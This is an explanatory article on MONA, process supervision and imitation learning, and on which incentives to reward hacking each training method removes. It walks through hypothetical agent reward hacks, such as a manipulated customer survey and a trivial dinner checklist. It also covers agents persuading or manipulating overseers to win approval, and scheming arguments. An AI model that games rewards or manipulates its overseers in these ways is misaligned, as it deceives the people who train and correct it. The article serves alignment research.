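# Myopic approval training, process supervision and imitation learning: which incentives to reward hacking each removes

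## Three ways to supervise an agent's steps

Myopic approval training, process supervision and imitation learning are ways to train an AI agent that works in many steps, such as one that writes software or makes purchases online. All three give feedback on individual steps, whereas the simplest training method rewards only the final result. In myopic approval training, an overseer rewards a step for how useful it is likely to be later. In process supervision, the overseer rewards a step for being correct. In imitation learning, the agent receives no reward and learns to reproduce what a human did in the same position.

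Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Myopic approval training, process supervision and imitation learning each remove some incentives to do this and leave others in place. The three methods are nearly equivalent for some purposes, and people often treat them that way, but they differ in which of these incentives they remove.

### Steps, rewards and returns

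Suppose a company trains a software assistant to arrange group dinners. A user describes the occasion in a message. The assistant turns the message into a checklist (vegetarian dishes, a quiet room, under £40 a head), then picks a restaurant and books it. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the message to the booking. The *policy* is the rule that determines the assistant's next action from what it has seen so far. If the assistant is a language model, the policy is the model.

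Each action is a *step*. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a step ends when a reward arrives or the environment responds in a way that the policy could react to. Several pages of reasoning therefore count as a single step if the model receives nothing back until it has finished. If someone grades every line of that reasoning, each line is a step.

A *reward* is a number that the agent is trained to increase, and the *overseer* is the person, team or other model whose judgement supplies it. In the dinner task, the overseer scores the checklist from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of its items, and the booking from 0 to 1 for the share of the checklist that the restaurant satisfies. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks later rewards slightly, so the return from the first step is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on.

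Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a policy by trial and error. Ordinarily, the agent runs through many episodes, and for each step the training algorithm adds the step's own reward to the discounted rewards of all later steps. It then makes the step more probable if the total is better than is typical from that position, and less probable if it is worse. So the mark for the booking also counts towards the training of the checklist. Much of the power of RL comes from crediting earlier steps for later rewards, because the agent can then learn moves that gain nothing now but lead to a win much later. *Myopic optimization* removes this credit by training each step only on its own reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero.

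### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Farquhar and colleagues split reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, an undesired action earns a high reward by itself. For example, the dinner assistant might describe a restaurant's back room as quiet without having checked, and the overseer might then mark that requirement as met. Sycophancy in chatbots is a real example, in which the model tells users what they already believe and human raters score the answer well.

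In *multi-step reward hacking*, an agent gets a high return from a strategy of at least two steps, none of which could produce that return alone. The dinner assistant might write a checklist of accurate but trivial items ("serves dinner", "has six chairs") and then book the first place with a free table. The careless booking would score badly against an honest checklist, and the trivial checklist has no advantage over an honest one until the assistant exploits it with a booking.

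A made-up example shows the effect of backward credit. Suppose the overseer gives an honest checklist 0.9, and a conscientious booking then satisfies 70% of it, for an undiscounted return of 1.6. The overseer finds the trivial checklist slightly odd and gives it 0.8, but the booking then scores 1.0, for a return of 1.8. Ordinary RL therefore favours the trivial checklist by 0.2, while myopic optimization compares only the first-step scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and favours the honest one. The overseer needs only a mild preference for the honest checklist at the first step and doesn't have to spot the trick.

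The argument is weaker without that mild preference. If both checklists scored 0.9, myopic optimization would favor neither, and the result would depend on the model's habits before training. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, said in an interview with Filan (2025) that he does not expect such ties to be normal. He argued that the preparatory steps of a multi-step hack tend to look weird to a human, who will mark them down without having worked out what they are for.

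Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons to focus on multi-step reward hacking: there are far more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can end in a situation no human has seen before, where nobody can say whether a high reward is deserved. Lindner expects multi-step reward hacking to be both more severe and much harder to fix. The argument is pragmatic and depends on the size of the step. If an agent can do something drastic in one step, preventing multi-step reward hacking doesn't make it safer, so designers have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

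### Approval, grades and demonstrations

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which rewards each step for its expected usefulness. An overseer estimates how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training maximizes the sum of that estimate and any immediate reward, one step at a time, and ignores any later reward. To make the estimate, the overseer may, for example, ask the agent to explain itself, commission research or run a prediction market, but must not let the agent continue and observe the results. Training therefore favours long-term plans that make sense to the overseer, and gives no extra credit to plans that work for reasons the overseer cannot see. The agent still has an incentive to make each step look better than it is.

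Grading a step for correctness comes from work on mathematical reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the method as rewarding each correct step instead of only the correct final answer. Human annotators read worked solutions and mark where they go wrong, and developers train a second model, a *process reward model* (PRM), to predict those marks for new solutions. The PRM can then pick the best of several solutions or supply the reward in RL. Correctness is a narrower standard than usefulness, since a true statement that leads nowhere can pass. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because judging correctness can take a little foresight. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) told their annotators to count as a major mistake any step that a solver would have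 to undo before reaching the right answer.

Imitation learning needs no scores. Developers collect records of people doing the task and adjust the model so that the recorded actions become more probable. For language models, this is usually called supervised fine-tuning. The training offers no reward to maximize, so it gives the agent no incentive to look for ways to inflate one, although the agent will copy the demonstrators' faults along with their skills. Uesato and colleagues class imitation of human-written solutions as the most process-based method they tried, because a person chose every step. They warn that if developers keep only the records that ended in a high score, the training depends on outcomes again and the method becomes closer to RL.

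### Two questions that separate the methods

Ways of supervising an agent's steps differ in whether they judge a step by a forecast, a check of correctness, a demonstration or an observed result. They also differ in whether rewards for later steps reinforce earlier ones. These two choices are largely independent, so the methods can be arranged in a grid.

| The judgement of a step rests on | Later rewards flow back | Later rewards do not flow back |
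|---|---|---|
| An overseer's forecast | Ordinary RL with approval as a step reward | MONA |
| Correctness | Process supervision with step grades summed over the episode | Process supervision with each step trained separately |
| A demonstration | (no reward to pass back) | Imitation learning |
| An observed result | Ordinary RL on outcomes | Myopic training on roll-outs |

(The answer on backward flow can also be "for a few steps". Developers can set an *optimization horizon*, the number of steps ahead whose rewards count.)

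Training reinforces a multi-step hack only if the eventual reward is credited to the step that prepared it. In the column where later rewards flow back, the training algorithm assigns this credit even when the overseer grades each step carefully. In the dinner example above, the overseer graded the checklist, but ordinary RL still favoured the trivial one. Farquhar and colleagues criticise process supervision as others have practised it for the same reason. They argue that, when it is combined with standard RL, the agent has an incentive to follow a process that both looks good and leads to a high outcome reward, as a well-disguised hack would.

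Scoring steps by observed results gives later reward another way to influence earlier steps. Developers can score a step using a *roll-out*, which plays the episode forward from that step to see what result it reaches. The algorithm then passes no reward backward, but the score already reflects the eventual payoff. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such scores for MONA, and multi-step hacking returned in one of their experiments when they used them.

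Only MONA, separately trained step grades and imitation close both routes. MONA and separately trained grades are similar, but MONA can offer more guidance, because grading steps only for correctness doesn't help an agent choose among correct steps. Even this difference can be small in practice. In the MONA coding experiment, the "approval" for the first step consisted of marks for whether the agent's test cases were valid and correct, which is about as close to a grade as to a forecast. The main experiments also gave the MONA and ordinary RL agents the same rewards, and changed only whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards. They are therefore good evidence about the effect of that credit, but no evidence that forecasts work better than grades.

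### Two meanings of "process supervision"

The vocabulary does not follow this grid, and it has confused people who know the subject well. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an early statement by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought, describes a spectrum from systems that people build from understandable subtasks, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to systems that developers optimize end to end on final results. In one of their examples, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions learns to choose whatever looks good in hindsight, judged by its returns, while a process-based adviser learns to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. This description does not separate approval from imitation or specify how credit moves between steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave most of the credit for any new ideas to Paul Christiano,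 an alignment researcher, and to Jonathan Uesato.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, adopted the phrase "process-based supervision" in 2022, having got the idea mainly from Christiano. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) that Karnofsky's version would let an AI brainstorm unobserved for five hours, as long as it had no internet access or human contact in the meantime. Byrnes had first assumed that the method must limit how much hidden thinking the AI does between visible steps. After a long comment thread about what Karnofsky meant, he concluded that this was wrong for Karnofsky's version, though it may be right for Ought's.

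As Byrnes describes it, Karnofsky's version requires the AI to think inside a sealed environment and then propose a step in the outside world, such as sending an email. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseers pause everything and judge how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out. They use that judgement to update the model, but only on what it did since the previous step was complete, so the training signal never covers a period in which real actions had consequences. This is myopic optimization with an overseer's forecast as the reward, proposed two years before the MONA paper.

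In machine-learning papers, "process supervision" came to mean grading reasoning steps, whether or not a step also gets credit for later rewards. Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode when they used a PRM for RL, so their step grades were myopic. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan and colleagues (2023) also used PRMs as a reward for RL, and they report that the function that combines the step scores is critical to performance. A reader who knows only that a model had "process supervision" can't tell which side of the grid it belongs on.

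Byrnes and Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, discussed the two usages in January 2025, in the comments under the post announcing the paper. Byrnes wrote that MONA looked awfully similar to the idea he had described, perhaps identical, yet the paper listed process supervision as something different. He suggested that this was because the mathematics papers cover both a pure form and a hybrid in which standard RL still propagates the rewards, while MONA concentrates on the pure form, and because the mathematics papers are about capabilities, while MONA is about safety. Shah confirmed that it was the same idea and said that Byrnes's explanation sounded "basically right". He was fairly sure that he had got the idea from Christiano or Christiano's blog posts, and also by way of Uesato, and he said that one aim of the paper had been to separate it clearly from other things called "process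 supervision".

The distinction between capabilities and safety is slightly too simple. Byrnes said he had not read the mathematics papers, and Uesato and colleagues do make a safety argument: if users rate an assistant's individual actions, an action that gradually shifts the users' preferences gets no credit for the easier ratings that follow. That argument works only if later ratings do not affect the reward for earlier actions, so one of the papers that Byrnes and Shah were contrasting with MONA already contained the myopic meaning.

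Another commenter asked Shah whether MONA just meant using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. Shah replied that it also meant not propagating rewards backwards in time, which he called "a semi-orthogonal axis". One can use process-based feedback and still propagate it. The two axes are only partly independent, as a limiting case from Farquhar and colleagues shows. An overseer could play out every episode in the real environment, note the final reward, and compute the approval for each step exactly as ordinary RL would have computed its credit. The agent would then have the same incentives as under ordinary RL, even though each step gets its own approval and the algorithm propagates nothing backwards.

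## Approval of foresighted steps: Christiano's proposal and its formal version

The idea behind MONA dates to 2014, about a decade before the method itself, when Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a target similar to their own non-myopic approval. They turned the idea into a training objective whose incentives they could analyse.

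### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Christiano contrasted approval-directed agents with goal-directed agents. The designers of a goal-directed agent have to say which outcomes are good, and the agent then looks for actions that bring them about. If the agent is powerful enough to affect the distant future, judging the outcomes requires evaluating that future, which no human overseer can do. Evaluating an action is easier, because the overseer only has to know what the agent knows and think about it for as long as the agent did.

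Christiano gave the example of a choice between two closed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who rewards outcomes has to find out where the diamond is, while an overseer who rates actions only has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence. If the overseer has the same evidence as the agent and thinks for at least as long, an agent that predicts the overseer's rating will choose the same box as an agent that predicts where the diamond is.

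On this argument, rating actions needs a less capable overseer than rating outcomes, but the overseer still has to keep up with the agent. Christiano's plan was to start with simple agents and human overseers, then let the overseers use existing agents as assistants when judging more capable ones. He also accepted that approval limits performance. An approval-directed chess player makes moves that look good both to itself and to its overseer, so the weaker of the two limits its play.

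In return, he expected mistakes to do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it. If an overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent just behaves carelessly, and somebody will probably notice unless the overseer also approves of concealment.

Approval needs a scale because a right-or-wrong mark doesn't distinguish a disastrous mistake from a minor one. Christiano showed this with the example of a bridge. Suppose the agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. Now suppose (these numbers are invented) that the overseer would rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −100 and an unnecessary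 detour 0.9. The expected rating of driving across falls to −0.01 and that of the detour rises to about 0.9, so the agent takes the detour.

### The approval term in MONA

At each step *i*, the agent is in some state *s*ᵢ and takes an action *a*ᵢ. Ordinary RL and MONA train the policy to choose the action that maximizes different quantities:

> Ordinary RL: *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …]
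>
> MONA: *r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

The E[…] in the first line is the discounted total of the rewards for all later steps, averaged over everything that might happen next. MONA drops that term. It keeps the *immediate reward* *r*ᴵ, the environment's reward for this step, and adds the *approval* *r*ᴬ, the overseer's forecast of the step's later usefulness. Lindner told Filan that the immediate reward mostly evaluates outcomes, so it is often zero for intermediate steps, and approval is then the only guidance. Developers can leave out approval if a short-sighted agent is good enough for the task. They can also collect a single score that combines immediate reward and approval.

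Both objectives contain an estimate of the future. In ordinary RL, the estimate comes from rewards the agent obtained, including rewards from strategies nobody understands. In MONA, the estimate is the overseer's forecast. The agent may still be able to work out a strategy the overseer couldn't follow, but it would earn nothing extra by using one. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that such strategies will usually have additional drawbacks.

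MONA also differs from Christiano's original proposal. His agent thinks about approval when it chooses an action, whereas MONA only specifies how training scores the action, so a MONA agent need not think about approval. Christiano later described a version that uses approval in training. The system normally carries out whatever action the learner proposes, but occasionally it sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it between −1 and 1. Training maximizes that score. This is close to the procedure that Karnofsky later called process-based supervision.

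### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the claim about incentives precise with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision, and utility nodes represent the quantities the agent maximizes. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could get more utility by controlling that thing directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved that, in a diagram with one decision, this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to a utility node.

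In ordinary RL, all the rewards from step *i* onwards are utility nodes. For any later step *j*, there is a path

> *a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ₊₁ → … → *s*ⱼ → *r*ⱼ

(In the diagram, *s*ᵢ is the state that the action produces, although in the equations above it is the state in which the agent acts.) The agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, because each lies on one of these paths.

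For a MONA agent, only two paths lead from an action to a utility node, *a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *r*ᴵᵢ and *a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *r*ᴬᵢ. The action still affects later states, which produce later rewards, but those rewards are not utility nodes for this decision, and no arrow leads from them to one. This gives Theorem 3.1, which states that when taking action *a*ᵢ, a MONA agent has a control incentive over the present state, immediate reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward.

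The proof is short because it relies on assumptions built into the diagram, which has no arrow from a later state back to the present approval. If the overseer watched what happened next before giving approval, this would add the path *a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ₊₁ → *r*ᴬᵢ, and by the same test the agent would have an incentive to control the later state. The theorem therefore holds only if the overseer bases approval on forecasts.

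Another problem, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its present approval. For example, it could make a human rater think that an action will lead to good results.

### The same choice under each method

Suppose a company trains an agent to improve customer satisfaction, measured by a survey that the agent runs. In the first step, the agent decides whom to survey. Step A is to survey a random sample of customers. Step B is to survey only customers who have just renewed their contracts, which sets up a manipulated score. In the second step, the agent handles complaints, and its reward is the average satisfaction in the survey.

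The overseer finds B a little odd and gives it an approval of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for A. The survey then yields 0.7 after A and 1.0 after B. Someone who checks only for errors gives both steps a correctness grade of 1, since both surveys work. A human analyst doing the same job picks A 95% of the time. All these numbers are invented.

| Training signal for the first step | Step A | Step B | Favoured step |
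|---|---|---|---|
| Approval plus later reward (ordinary RL) | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | B |
| Approval alone (MONA) | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Correctness grade plus later reward | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 | B |
| Correctness grade alone | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| The analyst's choices (imitation) | 95% | 5% | A, 95% of the time |

The sums leave out discounting. With a discount factor γ, ordinary RL compares 0.6 + 0.7γ with 0.5 + 1.0γ, and favours B whenever γ is above one third. Developers usually set γ close to 1, so ordinary RL would usually still favour B. The perfect imitator avoids B exactly as often as the analyst does, because it has no signal that would make it better than the analyst.

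Suppose the agent attaches a note to B, arguing that customers who have just renewed know the product best, and the overseer raises B's approval to 0.7 after reading it. MONA now favours B too, by 0.7 to 0.6. The imitator still picks A 95% of the time, because it copies choices the analyst made without reading the note. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its actions can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

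An agent can get around MONA by persuading the overseer, but MONA gives it no reason to argue for B in particular. A note that raised A's approval from 0.6 to 0.8 would earn more reward than the note about B, and the inflated survey score of 1.0 doesn't affect the reward at the first step. The agent ends up with B only if the overseer is easier to persuade of B than of A. That could happen, and it's hard to say how often, but the incentive to choose B is much weaker than in ordinary RL.

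### Ngo's objection: approval as a value function

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published an essay against myopic training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues cite it and thank him for conversations about the failures of myopia.

His argument uses the task's *Q-function*, Q(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting as well as possible. An overseer who wants a capable agent will try to approve of actions in proportion to their long-run value. If the overseer succeeds completely, approval equals Q, so the action with the highest approval also has the highest expected return. Myopic training on that approval then favours the same behaviour as ordinary RL on the original reward, including any reward hacks. In the survey example, an overseer who foresaw the satisfaction scores exactly and based approval on them would give A 0.7 and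 B 1.0, so MONA would choose B.

Farquhar and colleagues prove essentially the same thing but present it as good news. If approval equals the value of the future under an optimal policy, MONA produces an optimal policy, so short-sighted training doesn't necessarily reduce performance. They also prove that with an expert's value function as approval, MONA does at least as well as imitating the expert. Ngo's point is that the first result becomes a problem when the measured reward can be hacked. The optimal policy for that reward may well be the hack, and approval set this way would then reward it. MONA protects against multi-step hacks only when the overseer fails to foresee the high reward, or foresees it and disapproves of how the agent would get it.

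Ngo also showed that the equivalence runs the other way. For any approval function *M*, there is a reward function whose Q-function is *M*:

> *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *M*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. He took this to mean that myopic training makes no inherent difference, because there is always an ordinary training setup with the same best behaviour.

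The algebra is right, but it relates MONA to ordinary RL on a different and rather strange reward. In the survey example with γ = 1, the converted reward for the first step is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for A and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 for B. The second step then adds 0.7 or 1.0, bringing the totals to 0.6 and 0.5, so ordinary RL now favours A. It does so only because the conversion subtracts the second step's reward from the first step's reward in advance. Someone choosing between the two methods needs to compare them on the same rewards, and the equivalence doesn't provide that comparison.

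In a related reply to Ngo at the time, Rohin Shah argued that an overseer who supplies approval has already worked out which steps deserve credit, so converting the approval into a reward discards that work and makes the agent redo it.

Ngo acknowledged that the two kinds of training create different incentives if the agent can interfere with the training process. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to work toward a later opportunity to raise its reward this way, while a myopic agent does not. He didn't think this mattered much in practice, because he expected that an agent would hardly ever accidentally find a way to tamper with its training code. He also expected that an agent that tampered deliberately would already have intentions that its designers should have prevented.

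Shah defended myopic training mainly by arguing that a small error in approval is unlikely to make an extreme strategy the best one, whereas a small error in a reward function can. He gave the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points by going round in circles. A human approving individual actions wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah largely accepted that a human giving rewards would have prevented it too, but he thought people are better at giving approval than rewards. Ngo doubted that this would still be true if the myopic agents had to be competitive.

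By the end, Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge a step without estimating how good its consequences are. Shah thought they often can, especially if AI assistance makes the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo thought that an overseer who wants an agent to find new strategies has to judge steps by their expected consequences, and might as well wait and look at the real ones. They didn't settle this, and it still seems to be the main crux.

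Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the argument doesn't apply when the agent is trained to imitate the overseer. That training compares the agent's action with what the overseer would have done, so nobody has to judge where the action leads. Ngo granted this but doubted that imitation would be competitive with other methods.

### When the overseer imagines the future

Ngo's second argument doesn't depend on a perfect forecast. Suppose a myopic agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the novel it plans contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda persuades them before it is written, and they approve of the first paragraph because of it.

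An obvious objection is that nobody can imagine a novel in that much detail. Ngo replied that an overseer with that limit can't train a very capable agent either. The overseer has to foresee a rocket's design in detail to approve of the right bolts months before assembly. He thought it unlikely that the overseer's forecasts could be good enough for rockets but too vague for propaganda.

Filan put this argument to Lindner in 2025. Lindner conceded that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training, but said that training was much less likely to find it. In his view, the argument starts from an agent that is already planning to deceive its overseer and leaves out how training would produce such an agent through small improvements.

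Filan wasn't convinced, and offered a hypothetical in which small improvements are enough. An AI designs chemicals, and by chance one of them is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees being woozy and giving a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. Training then pushes the AI towards stronger intoxicants. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic, but Lindner conceded that he had no reason why it couldn't happen. Lindner thought the outcome reward had leaked into the approval.

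They then worked out that the leak is dangerous when the overseer can see that a plan will lead to a high reward but can't see why. In the survey example, this would be an overseer who knows from experience that method B produces excellent satisfaction scores but has never asked how. If the overseer doesn't notice that the reward will be high, the plan gets no special approval. If the overseer notices both the high reward and the bad way the agent would get it, the overseer disapproves.

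Lindner thought this middle case was rare for a person who thinks a plan through, though he agreed that a prediction market could end up in it. Filan suggested a more ordinary way it could arise. The AI might set up another optimizer, such as a company or a computer program, and tell it what to achieve. The overseer can check the instructions and correctly predict success without being able to foresee the methods. Lindner accepted the example and said he didn't think he and his co-authors had a general answer for how to design the approval to avoid such cases.

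In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, had argued more hopefully that if the overseer rates every action separately, a dangerous plan needs the overseer to approve many steps. Ngo replied that the approvals aren't independent, because the overseer rates every step by the same imagined result. Ngo's reply seems right for a single overseer with a fixed blind spot, but less clearly right for a mistake the overseer would make on one step and not on the next.

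### Asking the overseer before the consequences arrive

The timing of approval does give some protection. Lindner thinks a person who watches a simulation of themselves taking a drug and then approving of it would be more sceptical than someone who has already taken it.

In 2020, Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode before rating each action in it. Ngo answered that an agent could use its early actions to manipulate the overseer into approving all of them in retrospect. Shah agreed that, if manipulation is the worry, the overseer should give ratings before the episode has run long enough for manipulation to happen. MONA takes the strict position that the overseer may not observe any consequences of a step before rating it.

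Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, treats the timing of evaluation as the most valuable part of Christiano's idea. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for strengthening overseers with AI assistance, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work very well.) He takes the explanation from Abram Demski, who compared two ways an agent might cheat. An agent that maximizes the output of a utility function has a reason to edit the function. It loses that reason if it evaluates its plans with the current function, which gives no credit for the edit. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a human's evaluation has a reason to brainwash the human, but brainwashing scores badly if the agent evaluates plans by what the present human thinks of them.

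Byrnes thinks people sometimes work like this. Someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty won't normally lie to win that person's approval. The lie might succeed, but when they consider the plan, they imagine that the admired person would be appalled by it.

Byrnes describes an agent that consults an imagined overseer while it is still forming a plan, whereas MONA gives feedback on the step an agent finally takes. Byrnes's agent might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, too many for any human to judge, so it would need a learned substitute for the overseer. Nobody knows what would happen when the substitute and the real overseer disagreed. One commenter on the post had a similar worry, that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved this, and says that he has no plan for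 technical alignment.

He also repeats Demski's worry about capability. If an AI is inventing a new technology, the present overseer may not understand its plans at all, and so can't usefully approve of them.

### How much approval costs

The same worry applies to MONA. Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good one. In ordinary RL, the agent can get a high or low reward when the reply arrives, and the training algorithm passes the credit back to the email. A MONA overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it, before the reply arrives.

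Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer could have predicted its value.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was too pessimistic. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it, even if they didn't see why it was best. Filan said some opening moves discovered by Go programs are harder for people to appreciate, but looking about ten moves ahead is often enough. Lindner's own reason for optimism is that judging is easier than inventing. He can recognise an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have come up with, so he expects his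 feedback could train an agent to be better at research than he is.

Nobody seems to know how far this goes. To help find out, Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal and seeing how much better than the amateur it gets. Lindner liked the idea and thought it would not be very hard.

### Why there is no strict guarantee

Theorem 3.1 is about what the training objective rewards. For two separate reasons, it doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack.

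An agent trained on approval may still acquire goals of its own. Ngo argued that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted thinking, and Shah agreed. If approval depends on long-run usefulness, an agent that thinks about the long run will be better at getting approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this. They write that if developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, the model may pursue reward hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

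Joe Carlsmith makes a stronger claim in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will pretend to be aligned during training in order to gain power later. He thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about what happens after the episode ends, and that kind of goal would motivate such pretence. His claim also covers training on short episodes, if the aim is to produce long-term optimization. MONA with far-sighted approval seems to fit that description, at least when the approval rewards the agent for pursuing long-term goals. So the theorem rules out one route to long-term scheming, but the approval term might open another, and none of the MONA experiments was designed to detect whether it does.

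The other reason would apply even if the agent had no goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that a shorter optimization horizon always means less reward and less hacking. An agent makes a single choice between two paths. If it looks one step ahead, it takes the upper path, for a total reward of 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it takes the lower path, for a total of −91. Rewards of +1, −10 and +100 on the upper path, and −1, +10 and −100 on the lower one, would give these results. The one-step agent compares +1 with −1, and the two-step agent compares −9 with +9. An agent that looks all the way to the end chooses the upper path again, so return doesn't rise steadily with the horizon.

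A myopic agent may likewise take the first step of a long hack because that step looks good for some other reason. For example, the company might have better contact details for customers who have just renewed, so that B is the cheaper survey and the overseer approves of it for that reason. The agent would then choose B and get the inflated score, even though it receives no credit for that score.

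Farquhar and colleagues argue that finding a hack by accident like this is much less dangerous than optimizing to find one. They also think myopic agents are highly unlikely to find and exploit difficult, long-term hacks without explicit planning. That seems plausible to me for hacks that need many unusual steps, but less so for hacks like the survey, where the first step is an ordinary choice somebody might make innocently.

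## Grading reasoning steps: the GSM8K comparison

Ngo and Shah argued mostly about hypothetical agents. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in a natural-language task. They tested imitation, step grades and outcome training on the same 70-billion-parameter base language model, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Researchers now test models on much harder problems, but later work still builds on the study's distinction between two kinds of reward model.

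### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every GSM8K answer is an integer, so a program can check it. The *final-answer error rate* is the share of test problems on which the model gives the wrong integer. The *trace error rate* is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. Measuring it requires human raters, who read 200 correct-answer solutions from each model.

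In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to work out how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on final answers calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12. The answer is right, so this solution would earn full reward in training. Uesato and colleagues report trace error, which is bad reasoning behind a right answer, separately because developers can't filter it out as easily as wrong answers. Such solutions are the closest thing in the study to reward hacking, though this one is a mild case.

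Trace error is also hard to measure. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a whole solution was sound, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One model's average trace error was 11.4%, but it was 4.8% when counting only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and 18.0% when counting those in which at least one did.

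Newer models still make such errors on harder problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. This figure isn't comparable with those from GSM8K, because it counts false claims even in approaches that the model tried and then dropped. For engineering problems, *EngTrace* (2025) reports that an automatic check flagged arithmetic errors in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from five leading models.

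### How the two reward models get their labels

Each reward model in this study predicts a label of "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution. An *outcome-supervised reward model* (ORM) is trained with the same label on every step, based on whether the final answer was right. A *process-supervised reward model* (PRM) is trained with labels based on whether the steps so far are right.

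Two of the model's solutions show the difference. In the first, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south, and the model adds all three distances to find its final distance from home. In the second, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet, and the model writes that this is 0.2 litres for every ten feet, then reaches the right answer, 16, through confused reasoning.

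| Solution | Final answer | ORM labels | PRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Wrong | Every step incorrect | Correct until the model adds the northward leg, incorrect from there |
| Boat | Right | Every step correct | Correct until the 0.2 litres, incorrect from there |

A program can produce ORM labels for any number of sampled solutions. The PRM labels came from human annotators, who compared the model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as annotators. After removing unreliable ratings, Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 annotated solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. This was so little data that they started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters. The PRM had therefore been trained on outcome labels before it was trained on step labels, so comparing the two reward models does not cleanly separate the effects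 of outcome and process supervision.

The labels also differ in whether results can affect the rewards for earlier steps. An ORM learns from how sampled solutions ended, and its score estimates the probability that a solution will end in the right answer. Developers who rewarded each step separately by its ORM score would therefore still be rewarding observed results. A PRM label, by contrast, depends only on the step and the steps before it.

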